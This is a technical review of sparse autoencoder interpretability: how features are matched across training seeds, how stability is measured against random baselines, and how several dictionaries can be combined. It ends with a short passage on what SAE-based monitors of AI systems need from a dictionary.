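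At the usual threshold of c = 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the features always fire together. Li's limit for a good match is an error of 0.25, which requires cρ to be at least 0.87. The features in a pair that barely passes the 0.7 threshold are therefore far from interchangeable. Li also tested whether removing either feature of a pair has the same effect on the model's output.

### Optimal transport

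Correlation requires two features to fire on exactly the same tokens. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, instead compare the contexts in which features fire. They developed the method for features from different layers, where decoder directions aren't directly comparable. It works as follows:

1. For each feature, find the K tokens on which it has its highest coefficients.
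2. Divide these coefficients by their sum, so that they become weights that add up to 1.
3. Represent each token by the model's activation vector at one chosen layer.
4. For two features, compute a cost for every pair of tokens, which is low if their vectors are similar.
5. Find the cheapest way to move the weights of one feature onto those of the other. The total cost, called a Wasserstein distance, measures how different the features are.
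6. Match each feature to the one at the smallest distance.

Suppose feature A has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two tokens, and feature B has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on two others. The costs are:

| | B's first token (0.5) | B's second token (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A's first token (0.6) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A's second token (0.4) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The optimal plan moves 0.5 from A's first token to B's first, the remaining 0.1 to B's second, and all 0.4 from A's second token to B's second. The distance is 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.22. The features never fire on the same token, so their correlation can't be high, but the distance is small because their contexts are similar.

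For runs on the same layer, step 3 is simple because both SAEs take the same vectors as input. But two dictionaries of 16,384 features form about 268 million pairs, each with its own transport problem, so researchers would probably have to use cosine similarity to pick a few candidates first. The method's tolerance for different tokens can help match features between seeds, but it could also make two features that divide one concept between them look alike, although neither can replace the other.

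### Average similarity and the share of shared features

Song and colleagues summarize the agreement between two dictionaries in one number, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). Despite its name, it uses cosine similarities of decoder directions and not correlations of coefficients. For dictionaries with n features each,

PW-MCC = (1/n) × max over π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

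where aᵢ is a direction from one run, b_π(i) is its partner in the other, and π ranges over all one-to-one assignments. In the 3-by-3 example, the PW-MCC is 2.35/3 = 0.78. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs of runs.

Because the score uses an absolute value, it counts opposite directions as a perfect match. This makes sense if coefficients can be negative, but in standard SAEs they can't, so a feature and its opposite do different things. Since many dictionaries contain nearly opposite directions, the score may overstate agreement somewhat.

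Song and colleagues got a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M. This is an average similarity, while the 30% of shared features that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama is the share of features whose match reaches a threshold, so both results can be true. If three of ten pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other seven have 0.60, the mean is about 0.70, but only 30% of the pairs reach the 0.7 threshold. Lim and colleagues report both measures for one set of SAEs. The average similarity to the nearest neighbor was 0.79, and 64% of features had a match in both other runs.

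The difference in measures doesn't fully explain the gap. If only 30% of pairs reached 0.7 and the rest fell just short, the mean could be at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. So Song and colleagues' dictionaries must have had a larger share of pairs that reached 0.7, probably a much larger one. In one comparison, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs (83%) had a similarity of at least 0.58. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, even the better group of pairs averaged only 0.72, so the mean over all pairs was lower.

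Several differences in the experiments could explain this. Song and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, trained on a different part of the model, and chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to be similar. The 30% comes from a dictionary eight times as large, trained on a much bigger model.

A mean also hides the least similar pairs. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the features in each pair and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58, 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.7 for the lowest group. They rated only 20 pairs per group, but the trend is clear. A dictionary with a PW-MCC of 0.80 can still contain thousands of features whose assigned partners mean something else.

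### Reappearance probability

For building a consensus dictionary, a score for each feature is more useful than a score for the whole run. Gerasimov and colleagues define a feature's reappearance probability as the chance that an independently seeded run contains a feature with a cosine similarity of at least θ to it. To estimate it, they choose one run as the anchor and compare it with N others:

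p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a match for feature i) / N

Their main experiment used 96 runs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with the TopK design (k = 64) from the first section's table. They compared each feature of the anchor with the other 95 runs, setting θ to 0.7. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, with matches in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and 10% were unstable, with matches in at most four. The remaining 38% must have averaged around 0.6, given the overall mean.

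Few features therefore have a match probability near the average of 0.75. If every feature had a probability of 0.75, nearly all would match in 60 to 80 of the other runs, and almost none would count as stable or unstable.

In SAEs with 16,384 features, the unstable share varied widely between models and layers, from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B to 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Under a nearest-neighbor rule, each feature has more candidate matches in a larger dictionary, which may partly offset the greater variety of features learned.

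Raising the threshold θ lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share for every type of SAE, though the main differences between types remained. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold and matching rule.

### How much a few runs can show

Most researchers can't train 96 SAEs, and a small number of runs says little about any single feature. If a feature has reappearance probability p, the chance that N other runs all lack it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p for a feature that no other run contains:

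p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For nine other runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/9) = 0.28. A feature that is absent from all nine could still appear in more than a quarter of future runs. The same reasoning gives a lower bound for a feature that every other run contains:

| Other runs | Absent from all: p is at most | Present in all: p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
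| 59 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Showing that a feature meets either of Gerasimov and colleagues' cutoffs takes at least 59 other runs, and 59 are enough only if they all give the same result. With two other runs, as in Lim and colleagues' main experiment, a feature that has a 0.5 probability of matching in each run has a 25% chance of counting as stable and a 25% chance of counting as unstable.

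In a large dictionary, a filter that deletes features found in only one run will delete many that would recur in further runs. If 1,000 features each have a 0.2 probability of appearing in any other run, about 134 of them will be absent from all nine other runs.

Claims about a whole dictionary need far fewer runs because they rest on averages over thousands of features. Song and colleagues consider two or three runs enough for a stable estimate of PW-MCC.

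### What unrelated dictionaries would score

Even random dictionaries have some similarity, because each feature gets to pick the best of thousands of candidates. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically around 1/√d, or 0.04 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The highest similarity between one direction and n random ones is roughly

√(2 ln n / d)

For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, this gives √(19.4/768) = 0.16, a slight overestimate. A more exact calculation gives an average of 0.14. Either way, a threshold of 0.7 is far too high for random directions to pass.

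The null baseline matters more for average scores. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives it from the statistics of the largest similarity among random directions and reports agreement with simulation to within 0.03%. The paper then divides the average nearest-neighbor similarity of two SAEs by this baseline. For a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random value.

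*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar gap. When autoencoders are trained with little compute, reconstruction can look finished while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of its random baseline. Longer training increased decoder similarity, but agreement on when features fire and what they do lagged behind.

Multiples of the random baseline are hard to compare across models because the baseline depends on the number of dimensions. In Liu's 128-dimensional model, the baseline is about 0.30, so the similarity of 0.73 is about 2.4 times random. The same similarity would be over five times random in 768 dimensions. An alternative is to rescale the score so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, as the adjusted Rand index does for clusterings. For Liu's result, this gives (0.73 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.61.

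A score well above the random baseline doesn't prove that two runs found the same features. In Ghosh and colleagues' 5-million-token comparison, the average matched similarity was 0.454, while random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would score about 0.08. Yet only 2.2% of features met the strict rule. Liu also found that restarting dead units briefly raised similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, above its final value, and attributes this spike to the training procedure rather than to anything the SAEs had learned.

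Random directions are an easy baseline to beat because real activations don't spread evenly in all directions. SAEs tend to place their features along the directions where activations vary most, which makes any two dictionaries somewhat similar. This probably explains why even the poorly matched pairs in Paulo and Belrose's experiment averaged 0.33, compared with about 0.15 for the best match among random directions.

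Lim and colleagues used a baseline that preserves more of the structure. They rotated one of the two dictionaries at random, which leaves the angles between its features unchanged but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair reached 0.7 after the rotation. But the rotated features no longer point toward the directions in which activations vary most, so this test doesn't fully address the problem either.

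Li's control for image models uses SAEs trained on artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real ones. Features that match between an SAE trained on real activations and one trained on artificial activations probably reflect only those variances and correlations. M3C uses the same idea to test clusters.

### SAEs trained on a random network

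Another control keeps the text and the training procedure but removes what the language model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues did this by using a GPT-2 with random weights. Most features of the SAEs trained on it were unstable across a wide range of thresholds, whereas the SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group.

Other quality measures don't pass this test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests two reasons why SAEs on a random network can look interpretable. The input may already be a mixture of many sparse parts, a structure the network largely preserves, or the network may add such structure itself. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that features from their random GPT-2 could score high on interpretability even though they rarely reappeared.

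Korznikov and colleagues found a similar weakness when they kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or limited how far the decoder could move from them, and trained the rest. The resulting SAEs scored up to 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 at detecting known concepts with single features, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a matched feature is real, unless researchers also report the scores of a partly random SAE.

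The random-network control compares the overall shares of stable features, so it can't show that any particular stable feature reflects something the model learned. It also can't test for mistakes such as absorption, which occur only when the activations have real structure.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs only to find out which features recur is expensive. Lim and colleagues tried to predict the answer from a single run. For each feature, they computed six statistics:

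- how often it fires
- its average coefficient when it fires
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder offset
- its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary, which they call neighbor crowding

A logistic regression was then fitted to distinguish stable features, which had matches in both other runs, from unstable features, which had none. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

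On Pythia-70m with k = 64, the six statistics together reached an AUROC of 0.869. Firing frequency alone reached only 0.610, although features that fire more often tend to match better. Neighbor crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.816, and features with close neighbors were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought that an isolated direction would be easy to learn in every run, while different runs could learn different directions in a crowded region.

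Two checks count against the possibility that crowding makes accidental matches easier, with features in dense regions exceeding 0.7 similarity to some direction other than their true counterpart. When Lim and colleagues replaced the real labels with labels based on similarity to a rotated dictionary, crowding predicted the new labels no better than chance. Matched features also fired together more consistently in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary than in the most isolated tenth, with median correlations of 0.95 and 0.87. Lim and colleagues suggest that dense regions may represent important concepts for which every run learns several features.

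The AUROC applies only to the clearer cases, because it excludes features that matched in just one of the other two runs and features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. These exclusions covered about a fifth of the dictionary in the SAEs for Pythia-160m. The labels are also noisy with only three runs. Cleaner labels seem to help, since the AUROC of neighbor crowding rose from 0.812 to 0.857 when five runs replaced three.

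The classifier transferred well to larger models of the same family. Fitted on Pythia-70m, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160m, compared with 0.852 for a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2's labels, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, which is worse than random. A classifier fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored only about 0.70 on SAEs trained on a billion.

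Other information from a single run also helps predict whether a feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only short automated descriptions of features, and it separated stable from unstable ones with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned word fragments.

These methods could reduce the computation needed for filtering, since researchers would need many runs only once, to fit a classifier for a family of models. But a consensus dictionary would still need the other runs, because a classifier can only rank the features a run found, not supply the ones it missed.

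## Combining several sparse autoencoder dictionaries into one

A matching rule shows which features recur but leaves the dictionaries separate. The easiest way to combine them is to keep every feature. Other methods keep only the most reproducible features or move features from one SAE into another, and a cNMF-style merge would average the copies of each feature. Every method has to handle duplicates and needs a way to compute coefficients for the new dictionary.

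### Keeping every feature

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, run several SAEs on the same activation and average their reconstructions. They prove that this is equivalent to placing all the features side by side. For J SAEs, let Dⱼ be the decoder of SAE j, zⱼ its coefficients and dⱼ its constant vector. Then

(1/J) Σⱼ (Dⱼzⱼ + dⱼ) = [D₁ … D_J] (z₁/J, …, z_J/J) + (1/J) Σⱼ dⱼ

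The right-hand side is a single decoder with J times as many features. The directions stay the same, and every coefficient is divided by J. Each SAE keeps its own encoder, so nothing needs refitting.

For example, suppose two SAEs each reconstruct the activation (2, 1) with one feature. The first uses the direction (1, 0) with a coefficient of 2, which leaves a squared error of 1. The second uses (0.8, 0.6) with a coefficient of 2.2, which gives (1.76, 1.32) and a squared error of 0.16. The concatenated dictionary uses both features with their coefficients halved to 1 and 1.1, which gives (1.88, 0.66) and a squared error of 0.13.

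However, the description of the activation is now twice as long. Eight TopK SAEs with k = 64 would together use 512 features per input, many of them duplicates. In the main GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8,500 of the 16,384 features in a run reappeared in nearly all other runs, so concatenating eight of those SAEs would store about eight copies of each recurring feature.

Gadgil and colleagues call this method naive bagging. Ordinary bagging trains each model on a different random sample of the data, but here only the initial weights differ. They also tried boosting, which trains the SAEs one after another. The first SAE learns to reconstruct the activations, and each later one learns to reconstruct the error that remains. The final reconstruction is the sum of all the outputs. Boosting produces fewer duplicates, but it isn't a consensus method, because each SAE is trained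 to find what the earlier ones missed.

The experiments used ensembles of eight SAEs trained on three language models, with ReLU SAEs for the single-layer GELU-1L, TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M and JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they included an expanded SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble.

| Model | Dictionary | Explained variance | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Single SAE | 0.875 | 0.705 |
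| | Expanded SAE | 0.946 | 0.372 |
| | Bagging | 0.895 | 0.745 |
| | Boosting | 0.961 | 0.707 |
| Pythia 160M | Single SAE | 0.906 | 0.677 |
| | Expanded SAE | 0.987 | 0.204 |
| | Bagging | 0.929 | 0.731 |
| | Boosting | 0.998 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Single SAE | 0.920 | 0.581 |
| | Expanded SAE | 0.948 | 0.268 |
| | Bagging | 0.974 | 0.633 |
| | Boosting | 0.995 | 0.583 |

Bagging improved explained variance on all three models, and boosting improved it more. There is a limit to what bagging can do, though. If m is the average reconstruction of an activation x over all possible seeds, and v is the variance of a single run's reconstruction around m, then the expected squared error of J averaged runs is

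‖x − m‖² + v/J

More runs shrink only the second term. The first is an error that the seeds have in common.

The published errors allow a rough estimate of both terms. On Gemma, the squared error fell from 717 for one SAE to 234 for eight, which implies a common error of about 165, or 23% of the original. On Pythia, it fell only from 33.0 to 24.7, which implies a common error of about 23.5, so even an unlimited number of runs would leave about 71% of the original error.

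Bagging also takes eight times as much computation as one run. On a single H100 GPU, one Gemma SAE took 11 hours to train and eight took 89. Boosting took 125 hours and, unlike bagging, can't train its SAEs in parallel.

### Why the stability score rises

Bagging's apparent gain in feature stability in the table is an effect of how the score is calculated. Gadgil and colleagues built five ensembles of each kind. For every feature, they took the highest cosine similarity to any feature in the other four ensembles, then averaged these values. Each feature of a single SAE is therefore compared with the features of four other SAEs, while each feature of a bagged ensemble is compared with the features of 32.

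Bagging leaves every direction unchanged, so the rise from 0.581 to 0.633 on Gemma can only come from the larger number of candidates. If a feature appears in 10% of runs, the chance that at least one other SAE contains it is 34% with four other SAEs and 97% with 32, so the feature gets a much better score even though it is no more reproducible.

A higher score means that two research groups who each train eight SAEs are more likely to have the same features somewhere in their ensembles. It doesn't show that a given feature is more trustworthy.

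The expanded SAE has as many candidates as the ensembles and scores far lower, but this is weak evidence about what bagging does to features. The low score probably reflects the expanded SAE's size and density. Gadgil and colleagues trained it to use about as many active features per input as the boosted ensemble, and larger dictionaries and larger values of k both lowered agreement in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiments.

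A fairer test would compare each feature with one randomly chosen SAE from each of the other ensembles. Bagged features would then score the same as single-SAE features, apart from sampling error. Boosted features might well score lower, since they barely outscored single-SAE features even with eight times as many candidates.

### Selecting the most reproducible features

Gerasimov and colleagues remove the duplicates and keep the dictionary at its original size. Their procedure is:

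1. Train several SAEs that differ only in the seed.
2. Go through all their features in order, one SAE after another. Add a feature to the pool only if its cosine similarity to every feature already there is below 0.7.
3. Estimate each pooled feature's reappearance probability from the source SAEs.
4. Build a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest probabilities.
5. Tune it on about 2 million tokens, or 0.2% of the billion used to train each source SAE.

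After tuning, the new SAE explained essentially as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE given the same extra training, and it had far fewer unstable features. This required only a modest number of source SAEs. Even with four, the selection favored reproducible features.

They also built SAEs from the least reproducible features in the pool and from a random sample of it. The least reproducible features did worse than random initial weights with the same amount of tuning, but the random sample came close to the baseline or matched it. Explained variance is therefore weak evidence of whether the selection picked the right features. The lower share of unstable features is better evidence for this method.

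Selection can't fill a dictionary of this size with stable features alone. If every feature in a run corresponds to one feature in the pool, the reappearance probabilities in the pool must add up to about 16,384. The roughly 8,500 stable features account for about half of this total, so the remaining places have to go to features that recur less often. In one example, the least reproducible selected feature had a reappearance probability of about 0.3.

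Tuning then partly undid the selection by shifting some features toward directions with lower reappearance probabilities. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction and aren't merely random artifacts. That seems plausible, because the selection leaves parts of the activations poorly covered, and training will move features to fill the gaps. If so, longer tuning might bring back more of the instability that the selection removed, and a researcher who wants the tuned SAE to be a consensus dictionary should measure reappearance again after tuning.

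### How deduplication can discard distinct features

The deduplication rule compares each new feature only with those already in the pool. Suppose the pool contains K = (1, 0), and two other runs have the features A = (0.7, 0.714) and B = (0.7, −0.714). Both have a cosine similarity of 0.7 to K, so the rule discards them as duplicates. But the similarity between A and B is

0.7 × 0.7 − 0.714 × 0.714 ≈ −0.02

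A and B are almost perpendicular, but neither is in the pool. The result also depends on the order of the runs. If A comes first, the rule keeps A, discards K as its duplicate, and then keeps B.

The same problem affects the reappearance probability. If half of the other runs contain A and the other half contain B, every run has a match for K, so the estimate for K is 1 even if no other run learned K itself.

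This example is the worst case. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, A and B would usually differ from K in unrelated ways, so their similarity would be about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, still well below the threshold for a match.

A stricter threshold would help. If two features each have a similarity of at least c to a third, their similarity to each other is at least 2c² − 1. To guarantee that all the features discarded in favor of K also match each other at 0.7, c must be at least 0.92. But noisy copies of the same feature would then count as different features more often, leaving more duplicates in the pool.

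### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

Combining SAEs of different sizes raises the same question of which features are new. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bussmann and Leask tried to move features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They used ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

A feature in the larger SAE counted as novel if its highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE was 0.7 or less. For example, the 1,536-feature SAE had a feature that responds to "make sure", and no feature in the 768-feature SAE had a similarity to it above 0.36. Features above 0.7 mostly represented information that the smaller SAE already had, often in a more specific form.

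They then added the 1,536 features to the smaller SAE one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error:

| | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel features (similarity of 0.7 or less) | 628 | 29 |
| Similar features (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

Most of the similar features increased the error because the small SAE already represented their information, so adding them duplicated it in the reconstruction. Adding all 657 novel features together reduced the error by almost 10%. Using the threshold to predict that novel features reduce the error and similar ones increase it would be right for about 80% of the features.

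For the similar features, Bussmann and Leask used swaps. They treated a feature in the large SAE as the child of a feature in the small SAE if the similarity between the two was above 0.7. A swap removes the parents from the small SAE and inserts their children. Most swaps slightly increased the error but reduced the number of active features. They could move gradually from the small SAE to the large one by adding the novel features first and then making the swaps.

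They also combined more than two SAEs. They started with the smallest and went through the rest in order of size, adding each feature whose similarity to every feature already collected was below 0.7. Then they retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens. The resulting SAE, with 40,214 features, reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. It also used many more features per input, because the method added features without swapping any. A stitched SAE with 10,485 features had about 110 active per input, compared with 44 in an ordinary SAE with 12,288. An ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also reconstruct better, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from stitching.

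The decoder had to be retrained because when two features share part of a direction, their sum includes that part twice, even if their similarity is below 0.7. Bagging avoids this by dividing the coefficients by the number of SAEs. Any method that takes features from several runs without scaling down their coefficients needs some retraining or a new encoder.

### What a cNMF-style merge would need

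In the methods above, each feature comes from one particular run, perhaps with some tuning. cNMF instead combines the copies from many runs, which should make each direction more accurate. Suppose ten runs each learn a copy of a feature with a similarity of 0.9 to the true direction, and their errors are independent. Any two copies then have a similarity of about 0.81, while the average of all ten has a similarity of 0.99 to the true direction. Averaging would not remove errors that all the runs make, such as absorption.

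The following is a construction that adapts cNMF to SAEs, not a tested method:

1. Train R SAEs with different seeds, preferably on different parts of the text. Scale all decoder directions to length 1 and stack them.
2. For each feature, find its nearest neighbor in every other run. Drop the feature unless its neighbors in enough runs exceed a similarity threshold.
3. Link features from different runs if each is the other's nearest neighbor and their similarity exceeds the threshold. Divide the linked features into groups, with at most one feature from each run in a group.
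4. Discard groups that contain features from too few runs.
5. Average the directions in each remaining group and scale the result to length 1.
6. Keep these directions fixed and train a new encoder for them.

Step 2 is the density filter. Unlike cNMF's filter, it counts the runs in which a feature appears, because several similar features from one run could otherwise make each other look reproducible. With ten runs and a requirement of at least three, a feature found in one run would have a 98% chance of passing if its probability of reappearing in each other run were 0.5. The chance would be 56% at a probability of 0.2 and 7% at 0.05.

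The links in step 3 determine the number of groups, so K doesn't have to be chosen in advance. But links can form chains, where A matches B and B matches C although A and C have little in common. Each group therefore needs a further check, such as a minimum similarity between each member and the group's average. That minimum should be higher than 0.7, because even the average of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of about 0.71 to both.

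The limit of one feature per run keeps the count of supporting runs accurate, but it doesn't resolve splits. If half of the runs have a single "dog" feature and the other half have separate features for large and small dogs, all three groups could pass the filter. The merged dictionary would then contain a combination of features that no run learned, and the broad feature would overlap with the narrow ones. Bussmann and Leask's results suggest that such overlaps would increase the error unless the new encoder learned to select between the overlapping features.

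Step 6 could start from the average of the old encoder rows in each group. These rows probably won't work well without further training, because each one learned to separate its feature from the others in its own dictionary. With TopK, the encoder would be trained to minimize

‖x − D TopK(Ex + e) − d‖²

with the merged decoder D held fixed. This would prevent the drift that Gerasimov and colleagues saw during tuning, but probably at some cost in explained variance. A fair comparison would be a single-run SAE with the same number of features and the same k. Sparse coding could replace the encoder altogether, at a higher cost per token.

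Merging the dictionaries would take little computation compared with training the SAEs. Ten GPT-2 SAEs together have 163,840 directions with 768 numbers each. Comparing every pair takes about 4 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. The full similarity table would need about 107 gigabytes, but a program can work through it in blocks and store only the links. Training the ten SAEs on a billion tokens each takes very roughly 10¹⁸ operations. The new encoder, however, might need anything from a few million tokens to about as many as another training run.

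Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, occupy similar regions of activation space in different runs. The density filter examines features one at a time, so it would delete these features even where the region recurs across runs. A merged dictionary could store such a region as a block of directions without implying that each direction is meaningful.

It isn't clear how much information such a block would carry, because the region is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the features use, was 59% to 65% of the full space, which in GPT-2 is more than 450 of 768 dimensions. For stable features, it was about 80%. Even a random subspace the size of the region would capture about 60% of the variation in directions spread evenly through the space, so the overlap between runs needs to be compared with that baseline.

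### Making single runs agree

Making individual runs agree more closely would leave less to merge. The simplest way is to replace TopK with ReLU and an L1 penalty, which makes SAEs far more repeatable but noticeably worse at reconstruction. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features, improves stability with less loss in reconstruction quality. It reduced the share of unstable features from 9.8% to 2.8%, while explained variance fell only from 0.892 to 0.876.

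Giving up some sparsity by allowing more active features can also improve stability. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features had the same explained variance (0.902) as a TopK SAE with 80, but only 3.8% of its features were unstable, compared with 11.8% for the TopK SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss so that errors counted more in directions where activations vary little. This made features more stable but substantially lowered explained variance.

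**Aligned training.** In a standard SAE, a feature's encoder row and decoder direction can differ freely. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require their inner product to be exactly 1. If A is a freely trained vector and D the feature's decoder direction, the encoder row is

E = A + D (1 − A · D) / ‖D‖²

For D = (0.6, 0.8) and A = (1, 0), this gives E = (1.24, 0.32), and E · D = 1. An activation containing only this feature, with a coefficient of 3, then scores exactly 3 before any offset.

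Aligned training improved reconstruction on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B and almost eliminated dead features. In an experiment with 65,000 features on Gemma, aligned runs were also closer to each other than standard runs were throughout training. This is a rare case where greater stability does not seem to reduce explained variance. But part of the gain in agreement may come from having fewer dead features, since features that never learned anything would not be expected to match across runs.

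*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a small penalty on the squared weights during training. Because the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty affects only the encoder. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, it raised the share of live features common to three seeds from under 2% to about 35%, under a strict matching rule that compares encoders as well as decoders.

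The number of live features also fell sharply, to 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40. The number of shared features therefore rose from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn much the same thing.

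Their unregularized SAEs were also unusually dissimilar, with an average best similarity of at most 0.32. Lim and colleagues measured 0.79 for a smaller dictionary on the same family of models. The penalty might therefore help less when the unregularized SAEs are already more similar.

**Archetypal SAEs.** The most striking gain in stability comes from Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, who worked with vision models. They summarize the activations with k-means and require every feature's direction to be a weighted average of the resulting centers, plus a small correction:

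D = WC + Λ

Here D has one feature per row, C contains the centers, each row of W has non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Λ is the correction, which is limited in size. On the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched features of different runs rose from 0.542 to 0.927. Explained variance fell only slightly, from 0.895 to 0.893.

However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that every run started with the same dictionary, because all runs used the same centers and the same initial W. To test the constraint itself, they trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia 160M from random starting weights. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance between nearest features (1 minus their cosine similarity) fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17. In this test, the constraint slowed the runs' convergence toward a common solution.

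Next they started ordinary TopK SAEs from the same k-means centers, without the constraint. These agreed even more than the archetypal SAEs and reconstructed better. The table compares the results on Pythia with those of the other methods that report both quantities:

| Change from an ordinary TopK SAE | Model | Explained variance | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | GPT-2 | 0.892 → 0.833 | Unstable share 9.8% → 0.3% |
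| HierarchicalTopK | GPT-2 | 0.892 → 0.876 | Unstable share 9.8% → 2.8% |
| Archetypal constraint and shared start | DINOv2 | 0.895 → 0.893 | Average similarity 0.54 → 0.93 |
| Archetypal constraint and shared start | Pythia 160M | 0.937 → 0.758 | Average similarity 0.80 → 0.83 |
| Shared start only | Pythia 160M | 0.937 → 0.914 | Average similarity 0.80 → 0.89 |

Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of Pythia and, for DINOv2, only images of rabbits. They also didn't tune the settings, so the archetypal constraint could still help elsewhere. But Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text either.

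Starting runs from the same point makes their results repeatable, as do the computed starting points that Belford and colleagues used for topic models. But such runs would be poorly suited to building a consensus dictionary, because a merge would count agreement caused by the shared starting point as independent support.

*Ablating Archetypes* also found that k-means centers point in roughly the same direction because they share the average activation, which is often large. On Pythia, pairs of centers had an average cosine similarity of 0.362, which fell to 0.002 after subtracting the average activation. Anyone merging dictionaries by matching features on cosine similarity should therefore check whether the feature directions share such an offset.

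**Joint training.** Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. As with a shared start, the training setup produces some of the agreement, so this agreement can't serve as evidence the way agreement between independent runs can.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses joint training to connect different language models. Each of four models has its own encoder and decoder, but each feature number is meant to represent the same thing in all four. For each piece of text, the method scales the four models' sets of feature scores to the same length, adds them up and keeps the k features with the highest totals. In half of the training steps, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that the dictionary also works when only that model is running.

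The shared dictionary had an average explained variance of 0.803, compared with 0.831 for separate SAEs. This is a fairly small loss in exchange for features that correspond across models, since cosine similarity can't directly match features from different models. But the shared dictionary still comes from one training run, and a different seed could produce a different one.

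## Whether shared and merged features work better in use, including monitoring

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and agree with other runs but still not be much use for a practical task. Researchers have tested stable and merged features on some tasks, but mostly with common concepts or image models, whereas a monitor often has to catch something rare in text.

### What a monitor needs from a dictionary

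The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring should catch mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies early enough for an automatic safeguard or a human reviewer to step in.

A monitor that uses SAE features needs a feature, or a small group of them, that fires when the monitored behavior occurs and rarely otherwise. The feature should also keep its meaning when someone retrains the SAE, so that they don't have to redo its description and alarm threshold. The dictionary also has to cover behaviors that hardly ever appear in its training text.

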